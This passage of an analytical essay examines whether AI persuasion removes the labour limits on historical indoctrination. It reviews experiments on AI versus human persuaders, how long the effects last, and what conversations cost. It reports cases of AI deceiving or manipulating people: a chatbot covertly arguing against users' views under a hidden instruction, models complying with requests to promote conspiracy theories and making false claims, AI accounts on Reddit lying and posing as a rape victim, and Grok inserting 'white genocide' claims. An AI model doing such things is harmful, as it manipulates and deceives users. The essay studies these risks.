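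*Book Review*, a post about the book on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not gullible but points out that manipulators can still exploit their sensible responses to small social cues.

If Mercier is right, labour may have been scarcer than the history of radio suggests. A loudspeaker can deliver a message to everyone without giving them a reason to trust the speaker. The Unification Church's recruiters may have been short of time to earn trust, and broadcasting did not make earning it any faster.

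### Obedience without belief

Many rulers could do without their subjects' belief. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one really wants because of how others might react. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker still. A government can keep the opposition looking weak without persuading anyone, largely because citizens keep quiet in front of one another.

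Such obedience can end suddenly. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see two others protesting, and the other seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two who needed two companions becomes a little braver and needs only one, that person joins. There are then two protesters, so the next person joins, and soon all ten are protesting, even though nobody's opinion of the government has changed.

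*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) uses this idea to explain the revolutions of 1989. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that everyone, themselves included, was misled about whether an uprising could succeed. This gave the governments an "aura of invincibility". The Stasi could not save East Germany's government that autumn. More informants might have caught more dissidents, but they could not have made silent citizens support the government.

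A ruler who understands this danger has a reason to want conversion after all. Schools are the obvious place to seek it, and China's curriculum reform suggests that its government thinks so too.

### Where labour was the binding limit

Labour was clearly the main limit on how many people could be watched closely, since one target could occupy five watchers. The table gives the most likely answer for other goals. The evidence is strongest for surveillance and schools, and weakest for prisons, where nobody has good figures for staff or space.

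| Goal and setting | What probably ran out first | What more labour would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Following many people day and night | Watchers | Many more targets |
| Keeping a population outwardly obedient | Nothing, until people lost their fear | Earlier warning of dissent |
| Shaping children's views in schools | Trained teachers, while the system was growing | A faster start, and perhaps a larger effect per child |
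| Converting adults in prison | Prison places and years of confinement | Little, since prisoners did most of the work |
| Recruiting adults who could leave | Recruiters' time, then people willing to join | Faster growth up to a ceiling |
| Broadcasting to adults | Interest and trust | Little |
| Working on every adult individually | Trained and trusted staff | Unknown |

The last row matters most for the argument about AI, but there is little historical evidence about it. Giving each person in 1950s China one private hour with an official every week would have taken about 16 million full-time officials. The Party used groups of ten instead, which needed far fewer hours. The stays in Uyghur homes came closest to individual treatment on a mass scale, but they covered only one region, and their effects on belief are unknown. A shortage of labour probably kept governments from trying individual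 treatment on a whole country, so there is no evidence of how many people it would have converted.

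## Can AI persuade as well as a trained person?

In short text conversations about politics, AI now persuades people better than trained humans do. But most of the effect fades within months, and no experiment has tested whether AI can change a person's values the way thought reform tried to.

AI reached this level only recently. For a review published in 2023, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found no difference between AI and human communicators in changing attitudes or behaviour, but that AI did worse at changing people's intentions.

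### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, who described the shortage of human workers as a historical bottleneck, compared newer AI models with much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted fourteen minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

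The skilled persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for and earned £30 an hour while researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least 10,000 conversations.

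| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | Three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

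AI moved participants by about 13 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, none of the 275 did better than AI. The best moved participants by 9.9 points, four fewer than AI in the same analysis. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans.

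The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

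### Speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to type. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI slowed to the debaters' pace and held to roughly their length. It lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points.

AI can replace human persuaders by merely matching them, because even a slow AI that argues as well as a coached champion can hold thousands of conversations at once. In text conversations about policy, the hypothetical case in which AI persuades less well than cadres now looks unlikely.

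The contest handicapped the humans by making them type. They also could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while the other person was writing. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, which is close to the AI's 294. Cadres and missionaries worked by talking, so AI's lead over them might have been smaller. An AI that spoke aloud would also have to slow down to a pace its listener could follow.

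### What makes a model persuasive

The slowed-down AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and humans after adjusting for the number of claims. But slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages, so the experiment cannot show that the facts themselves persuaded people. People may simply take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case.

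*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same link in an even larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use an approach that canvassers use in long, sympathetic conversations, did worse than those given the plain instruction.

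A model's size mattered less than its training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training for persuasion raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. A small movement might therefore afford a model nearly as persuasive as a large state's, and a company's safeguards on its own models cannot stop others from training theirs to persuade.

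Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is surprising, given that cellmates in the Chinese prisons learned a newcomer's weaknesses and used them. But the models in the 2025 experiments had only a participant's opinion on the issue, the reasons they gave for it, and at most nine facts such as age and party. A cellmate knew far more after a month, and nobody has tested an AI that had that sort of information.

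Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from messages that invited interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Hackenburg's larger study is more convincing on this point because the result held for two models. But it compared a nine-minute conversation with a text that takes about a minute to read, so some of the gain may come from spending longer on the subject.

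Greater persuasiveness came with more mistakes. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other approaches. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones. The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from the false claims, since telling one of the models to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. But participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

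### Voters

People change their views less on questions where they have already taken sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part, knowing that the AI would try to persuade them. In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland reports that this was about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the two previous presidential campaigns.

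The effects were larger in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points, according to an article on Brewminate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a shift of more than ten points. The difference could be because most Americans had held a firm opinion of Trump for years by late 2024, while few people build their identity around a ballot measure on psychedelics. The experiments did not test this explanation. If it is right, chatbots have the least effect on the beliefs that matter most to an indoctrinator.

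### Getting people to act

Movements usually want their followers to act, and AI can persuade people to do that too. In the fourth of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some participants talked to AI, and others talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to AI.

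Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, assigned each of 14,779 British adults one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

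The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight approaches in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. But the approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and came last for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points.

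The AI changed opinions mainly among participants who did not already support the cause, but it won signatures mainly from those who did. The early Unification Church also had to change people's opinions and then get them to act, and it needed daily contact with members to turn verbal converts into active ones. AI might help a movement that already has many verbal converts more than one that has to start with opponents. But giving a signature or a few pence is a far smaller commitment than moving into a communal house.

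### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had discussed policy with a human or an AI. The 2,782 who responded had held their conversations five to ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. The team had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. However, people who had talked to AI were no more or less likely to return than those who had talked to humans.

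Shorter follow-ups are consistent with this. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted as long. When participants received another £1 four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvasser still had a detectable effect on the share they donated.

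Corrections of false beliefs may last longer than changes in policy opinions. In an experiment published in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by roughly 20%, with no sign of fading after two months. This may be because people keep hearing counterarguments to their policy opinions in the news, while few hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory.

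How quickly the effect fades determines how often someone would have to repeat the conversation, and therefore how much labour persuasion requires. A person working 2,000 hours a year could hold about 8,600 fourteen-minute conversations. Fewer than 6,000 people could therefore talk once to every adult in a country of 50 million in a year, but hardly any of the effect would remain by the following year.

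| How often every adult has a conversation | Full-time persuaders needed |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 5,800 |
| Once a month | 70,000 |
| Once a week | 300,000 |
| Every day | 2.1 million |

These figures leave out travel, training and supervision. But 70,000 is fewer than the Stasi employed in a country with a third as many people, so a determined state could have arranged a monthly talk without AI. Labour becomes a serious obstacle when the conversations are weekly or daily, and an AI can hold those as easily as annual ones.

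Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose one conversation produces a lasting change of 1.9 points, and a person has one every month for a year. If the effects add up, the total change is about 23 points. If each new conversation only renews the effect of the first, the lasting change is still 1.9 points. The 1.9 estimate is uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 3.3, so even if the effects add up, the total could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points.

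### A policy opinion and a set of values

People will change their answers after hearing an AI's arguments in a fourteen-minute conversation. Some of the change lasts for months, so it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. AI's advantage over skilled humans also held for all ten policies in the contest and for nearly every kind of participant.

Changing someone's values is a much bigger task than changing their mind about a housing policy. A person can do the latter and keep the same friends, job and religion. Charles Vincent's captors wanted him to describe twenty years of his life as a series of crimes, and the Unification Church asked its recruits to leave their homes. An experiment about a policy does not measure how willing people are to do such things.

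An average also doesn't show how much each person changed. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that one person in four moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. An indoctrinator who wants a small core of devoted followers would much prefer large shifts in a few people, while a government that wants majority support for a policy might be satisfied with a small shift in everyone.

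The participants also went straight back to their own families and news. Most of Lifton's Western subjects dropped their new beliefs once they returned to theirs, even after years of milieu control. The experiments could therefore understate how well an AI could persuade someone who heard from nobody else. They could also overstate how well it persuades people in ordinary life, because the participants were paid and had agreed to talk.

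A proper test would randomly assign people to months of conversation, measure their loyalties and moral beliefs as well as their opinions, and measure them again long after the conversations had stopped. Researchers are unlikely to get permission to do this with harmful beliefs. In the work on conspiracy theories discussed below, Costello's team would not let participants publish real posts and used mock ones instead. The best evidence may have to come from people who already talk to chatbots every day, some of whom grow attached to them.

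### Conspiracy theories and corrections

If people could tell true arguments from false ones, an indoctrinator with a false doctrine would be at a disadvantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested for this disadvantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

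| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Debunking conspiracies did not consistently change beliefs more on average than promoting them did, but it produced more large shifts. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion shifted 7% that far. Participants nonetheless rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked them, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

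Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as effective at debunking them. In about 15% of conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. In the rest, it still had some success by choosing true but misleading facts and leaving out their context.

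GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in at least 88% of conversations. Companies can evidently build a powerful model that refuses such work, but a government that wants to indoctrinate people can use a different model or train its own.

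Corrections worked very well. After the conversations that promoted false claims, participants had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted those claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, was 99% sure after talking to GPT-4o, and was 10% sure after the correction. Someone whose certainty swings that far in one sitting has not been lastingly converted. But the correction came immediately, and it might work less well on someone who had believed the claim for months and told their friends about it.

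People were also more willing to spread the corrections than the conspiracies. In the fourth experiment, debunking cut the share of participants who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants who had come to believe a theory were apparently still wary of saying so in public. This would hinder a movement that depends on converts to recruit others.

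Anyone who wants to correct or resist indoctrination can therefore use the same cheap labour. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes a chatbot built for this purpose. A user explains a belief in as much detail as they like, and the bot replies with reasons to doubt it. One reply was often enough to weaken the belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to theories about events that are still developing.

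Defenders gain from cheap AI labour only if they can reach the same people. In an open society, someone who hears one chatbot's case can ask another to check it, although they may not bother. A government that controls the network can keep the benefit to itself by deleting the correction, just as Chinese censors deleted a joke about Xi Jinping before a colleague could read it.

### Beyond the best humans

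Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned early on that AI could become superhumanly persuasive and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes", The Decoder reported. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders soon. Linch defines this as being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which wouldn't require hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

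Linch thinks that in laboratory settings, the AI of mid-2026 persuades better than professionals but not as well as the very best humans. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute also treats AI as already able to influence people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), she reports that AI systems beat humans at deception. AI also seems to have room to improve. The 2025 experiments imply that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and newer models may well do better.

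AI will probably need something other than more facts to go far beyond its present lead, such as better-chosen facts or a longer acquaintance with the listener, because people can read only so much. The AI in the contest with debaters sent each participant about 1,900 words containing 37 claims. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. If that pattern continued, tripling them again would add roughly another four points, but each participant would have to read some 5,700 words, which would take 24 minutes at 240 words a minute.

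People may also discount what an AI says if they know whose interests it serves. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus view among economists. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that everyone knows belongs to the government could have the same problem.

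Linch rates current AI's persuasiveness outside the laboratory somewhere between an ordinary person's and a professional's, because the impressive experimental results have so far had little visible effect on the world. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other office work has, and much more slowly than software engineering. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

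Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI can already replace a salesman or a diplomat. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because firms take time to change how they work and a new model can be much better than the one they tried.

Linch's definition of persuasion also includes changing what people think others believe or will do, for example by convincing each general that all the other generals support a coup. Kuran's account of 1989 suggests that an AI could help a ruler keep discontented citizens obedient by convincing each of them that their neighbours are content. None of the experiments on policies, voters, petitions or conspiracy theories measured this kind of persuasion.

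## Will people listen to an AI that is trying to change their minds?

Most people won't listen unless somebody pays them or makes them. Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion paid participants to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen, so the AI never had to find an audience, as a propagandist or recruiter does. When researchers let people use a chatbot as they liked, it seldom had a chance to argue. When other researchers advertised for people to talk to a chatbot, finding each person cost about seventy times as much as running the AI.

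### A chatbot that argued in passing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing this in ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and voice. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit paid users, but only 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

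Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The chatbot had to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation, inside a survey, with an AI that openly argued against their view.

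The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of changing people's minds, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money.

| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of arguing in passing | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
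| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for or against $1,500 a month for every adult (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is small and barely distinguishable from zero. On the question about $1,500 a month, the true effect could be anywhere from 3.7 percentage points in the intended direction to 1.6 points in the opposite direction.

The open conversation changed people's answers without relying on concealment. People who had it were far more likely than the control group to say that the AI was trying to persuade them.

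### Why the two results differ

The average participant in the stealth group had about 65 conversations in the eight weeks, and basic income came up in just over two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered basic income.

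That accounts for only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If meeting it in passing had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18,

about five times what the researchers found. Their own estimate for people who met the argument because of the instruction is 0.068 standard deviations. So the tenfold difference between the two results is roughly a factor of two for people who heard nothing, and a factor of five for the weak effect on those who heard something.

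The effect was probably weak partly because participants heard so little about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. With two such conversations per person, that is just over a hundred words in two months.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while some of the passing remarks were weeks old. If that effect had faded as fast as those in the earlier British experiments, it would have fallen to about 0.14 after a month, only twice 0.068. Participants who had an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey also showed a larger effect than the rest. But their own behaviour put them in that group, so Velez and colleagues warn against treating the difference as causal.

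The chatbot seems to have been competent at arguing. In separate one-off conversations about basic income, the two models behind it shifted people's views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. A similar hidden instruction also worked when the researchers paid participants to discuss social media, making them 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to it. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

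The experiment also offers a first hint that the effects of repeated persuasion may not accumulate, since the weekly surveys showed no growing effect. Within the stealth group, the third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as the bottom third, but their views did not shift further than that group's. This is weak evidence about daily or weekly conversations, because even the top third encountered the argument less than twice on average.

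### The risk of being noticed

A company or government that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often and argue for longer. Users could easily tell when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did something like this in May 2025. It began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Even though the stealth group used the restrained version of the chatbot, they rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the experiment, with both ratings about 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, but they were earning $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

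Dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot only if one is available. The risk of losing users therefore restrains a company with competitors much more than it restrains a state that decides which chatbots its citizens can use.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A developer could also train a model to be more persuasive, which might increase the effect of each mention. But most political subjects would give the chatbot fewer opportunities. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Even in the months before the 2026 midterm elections, only about 0.7% of conversations were about the elections. People who do raise politics probably have the firmest views.

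### What a conversation costs

Someone who wants the larger effect has to get people into an open conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured what that costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. That works out to $3.63 per conversation, plus about five cents for computing.

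In one of their survey experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. Chen and colleagues assumed that people who answered the advertisement would change as much. The cost of one lasting change of mind is then

($3.63 + $0.05) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74.

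Of that $74, computing accounts for one dollar. The other $73 is the price of getting someone to talk.

If a human persuader earning $20 an hour had typed for fourteen minutes with each person, their time would have cost $4.67 per conversation, and each lasting change of mind would have cost $166. Using AI instead removes more than half of that cost, but cheaper computing would now save little more. Halving its price again would save 50 cents per person persuaded, whereas halving the price of attention would save $36.

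Promising $1 for a conversation in the advertisement lowered the total cost somewhat, to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per person persuaded. The cost per person persuaded was $48 on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would change about 5,500 votes. Showing 130 million American adults the advertisement with the $1 offer would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes.

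### The comparison with human campaigning

Chen and colleagues estimate that traditional campaigning costs $100 per person persuaded, which makes AI look inexpensive. Simon (2026) cites the comparison in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, where he writes that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap".

However, the $100 is an estimated cost for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, not for human persuaders talking to people. In the survey experiment behind the figure, the human persuasion was a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the tuition policy. Such a video needs only one speaker however many people watch it, so its labour cost per viewer was already close to zero.

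The estimate also depends on a cautious assumption about how much of the effect survives outside a survey. Advertisements work less well in ordinary life, where people don't have to watch carefully. Chen and colleagues asked twelve experts how much of the effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The estimate uses 1% for the advertisements and no discount for the chatbot. The table applies the same discount to both.

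| Share of the survey effect that survives in ordinary life | YouTube advertisement, per person persuaded | Chatbot, per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | **$74** |
| 14% (the experts' median) | $7 | $530 |
| 1% (the lowest answer) | **$100** | $7,400 |

Chen and colleagues compared the two figures in bold. Someone who has clicked on an advertisement to talk about politics is paying attention, so the discount should probably be smaller for the chatbot than for the video. But if the experts' median is right, the advertisement costs a tenth as much as the chatbot even with no discount applied to the chatbot. The calculation is much better evidence about what makes AI persuasion expensive than about whether it is cheaper than what campaigns already do.

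Newer models are more persuasive than the two from late 2024 and early 2025 that Chen and colleagues used. If the lasting effect doubled to 10 percentage points, the cost would fall from $74 to $37, the same saving as finding people at half the price.

Reach has more room for improvement than persuasiveness, though. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, Ben Tappin argues that the most widely seen messages often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. The contest with elite debaters fits his argument. AI moved people about one and a half times as far as the debaters did, but the debaters would have a larger total effect if they reached twice as many people.

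### Why so little effect is visible outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI persuasion had affected the American midterms of November 2026 and found almost none. If AI persuades better than world-champion debaters, it should be changing elections by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

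An election result is only a rough measure of whether people will listen to an AI. Republicans might have done worse still without the advertisements, and voters who saw the AI-made advertisements were not talking with an AI. Tadepalli gives a more useful figure from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, where only 1.7% of those targeted replied.

| Invitation | Share who took it up |
|---|---|
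| Emails recruiting paid users for a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 0.09% enrolled |
| Advertisement offering $1 for a conversation (Chen and colleagues) | 0.9% sent at least two messages |
| Texts from a campaign's chatbot (Tadepalli) | 1.7% replied |

The second figure represents 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement. *Science* magazine used it in an August 2026 feature on AI persuasion, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). All three rates are below 2%, though they are not strictly comparable because many of the emails probably went unread.

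How much a low rate matters depends on what the persuader wants. Of the voters who replied to the campaign's chatbot, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. A million texts would therefore produce 1,700 to 3,400 long exchanges. That is too few to help a party that needs a majority, but it could be many prospects for a small movement. The Unification Church, for example, probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West. However, some of the voters who kept texting may already have supported the candidate.

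Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In its first report on operations using ChatGPT, OpenAI described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But such reports include only the operations that OpenAI caught, and an operation that attracts no attention may be easier to catch than one whose posts people share and discuss.

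In at least one case, AI has persuaded people outside the lab. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of human users did. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. People use that forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so the AI already had an attentive audience.

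Tadepalli suggests two further reasons why results in the laboratory differ from those outside it. People who volunteer for experiments may hold their beliefs loosely, and they tend to trust the AI by default. Neither can explain why, in the eight-week experiment, volunteers from the same pool changed their views ten times as much after an open conversation as after eight weeks of passing remarks. But they could explain why an open conversation would have less effect on people who don't volunteer. Many people also dislike being approached in this way. In a survey experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Britons and Americans rated campaign contact as less acceptable when it was openly persuasive, and also when it came from an AI.

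In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep reading little political news, however much AI they use, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce. They expect AI to matter more for surveillance, for producing material cheaply and for governments that control how models are built. The sceptical papers are less independent than their number suggests, since Kalla worked on both the cost study and the field experiment, and Velez worked on both the field experiment and the paper with Nyhan.

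It may also become easier to get people's attention without advertising. People already ask chatbots about work, health and money, and Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people ask them more. A company with 100 million adult users does not have to recruit them. If its chatbot shifted one in a hundred of them, the uncertain estimate from the stealth group, it would change a million minds, far more than the 57,000 votes from the advertisement. This would be difficult to keep secret because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

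### Audiences who have to attend

Schools, prisons and many workplaces can require people's attention. In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party launched a study app called Xuexi Qiangguo. The name means "Study the Great Nation", but it is also a pun on "Study Xi's Strong Nation". China Observers' *Xi Jinping's Ideology in the Age of AI* describes the app as voluntary on the surface, but many workplaces, schools and universities strongly encourage people to use it, and some require them to. The app also lets the Party measure people's study on a large scale. In the 1950s, this took a group leader for roughly every ten people.

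Unlike a radio or an app that distributes articles, a chatbot can answer a person's private doubts, as a cadre can. In 2024 the Chinese authorities announced that they were developing a language model trained on Xi Jinping's doctrine, and China Observers expects schools and Party training courses to use it once it is released.

The cost of computing would not seriously limit the use of such a model on everyone. At five cents each, weekly conversations with all 1.4 billion people in China would cost about $3.6 billion a year, roughly 2% of what China reportedly spent on domestic security in 2019. That price is for a short exchange in which the chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words, so an hour's discussion would cost more, but a large state could afford even ten times as much. Without AI, doing this in the 1950s would have taken some 16 million full-time officials.

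A study session takes as much of the audience's time when a chatbot leads it as when a cadre does. An hour a week is 2.5% of a forty-hour working week, and the old study groups' one to four hours a day would take up far more. A government that cares about economic growth therefore still has a reason to keep compulsory study short.

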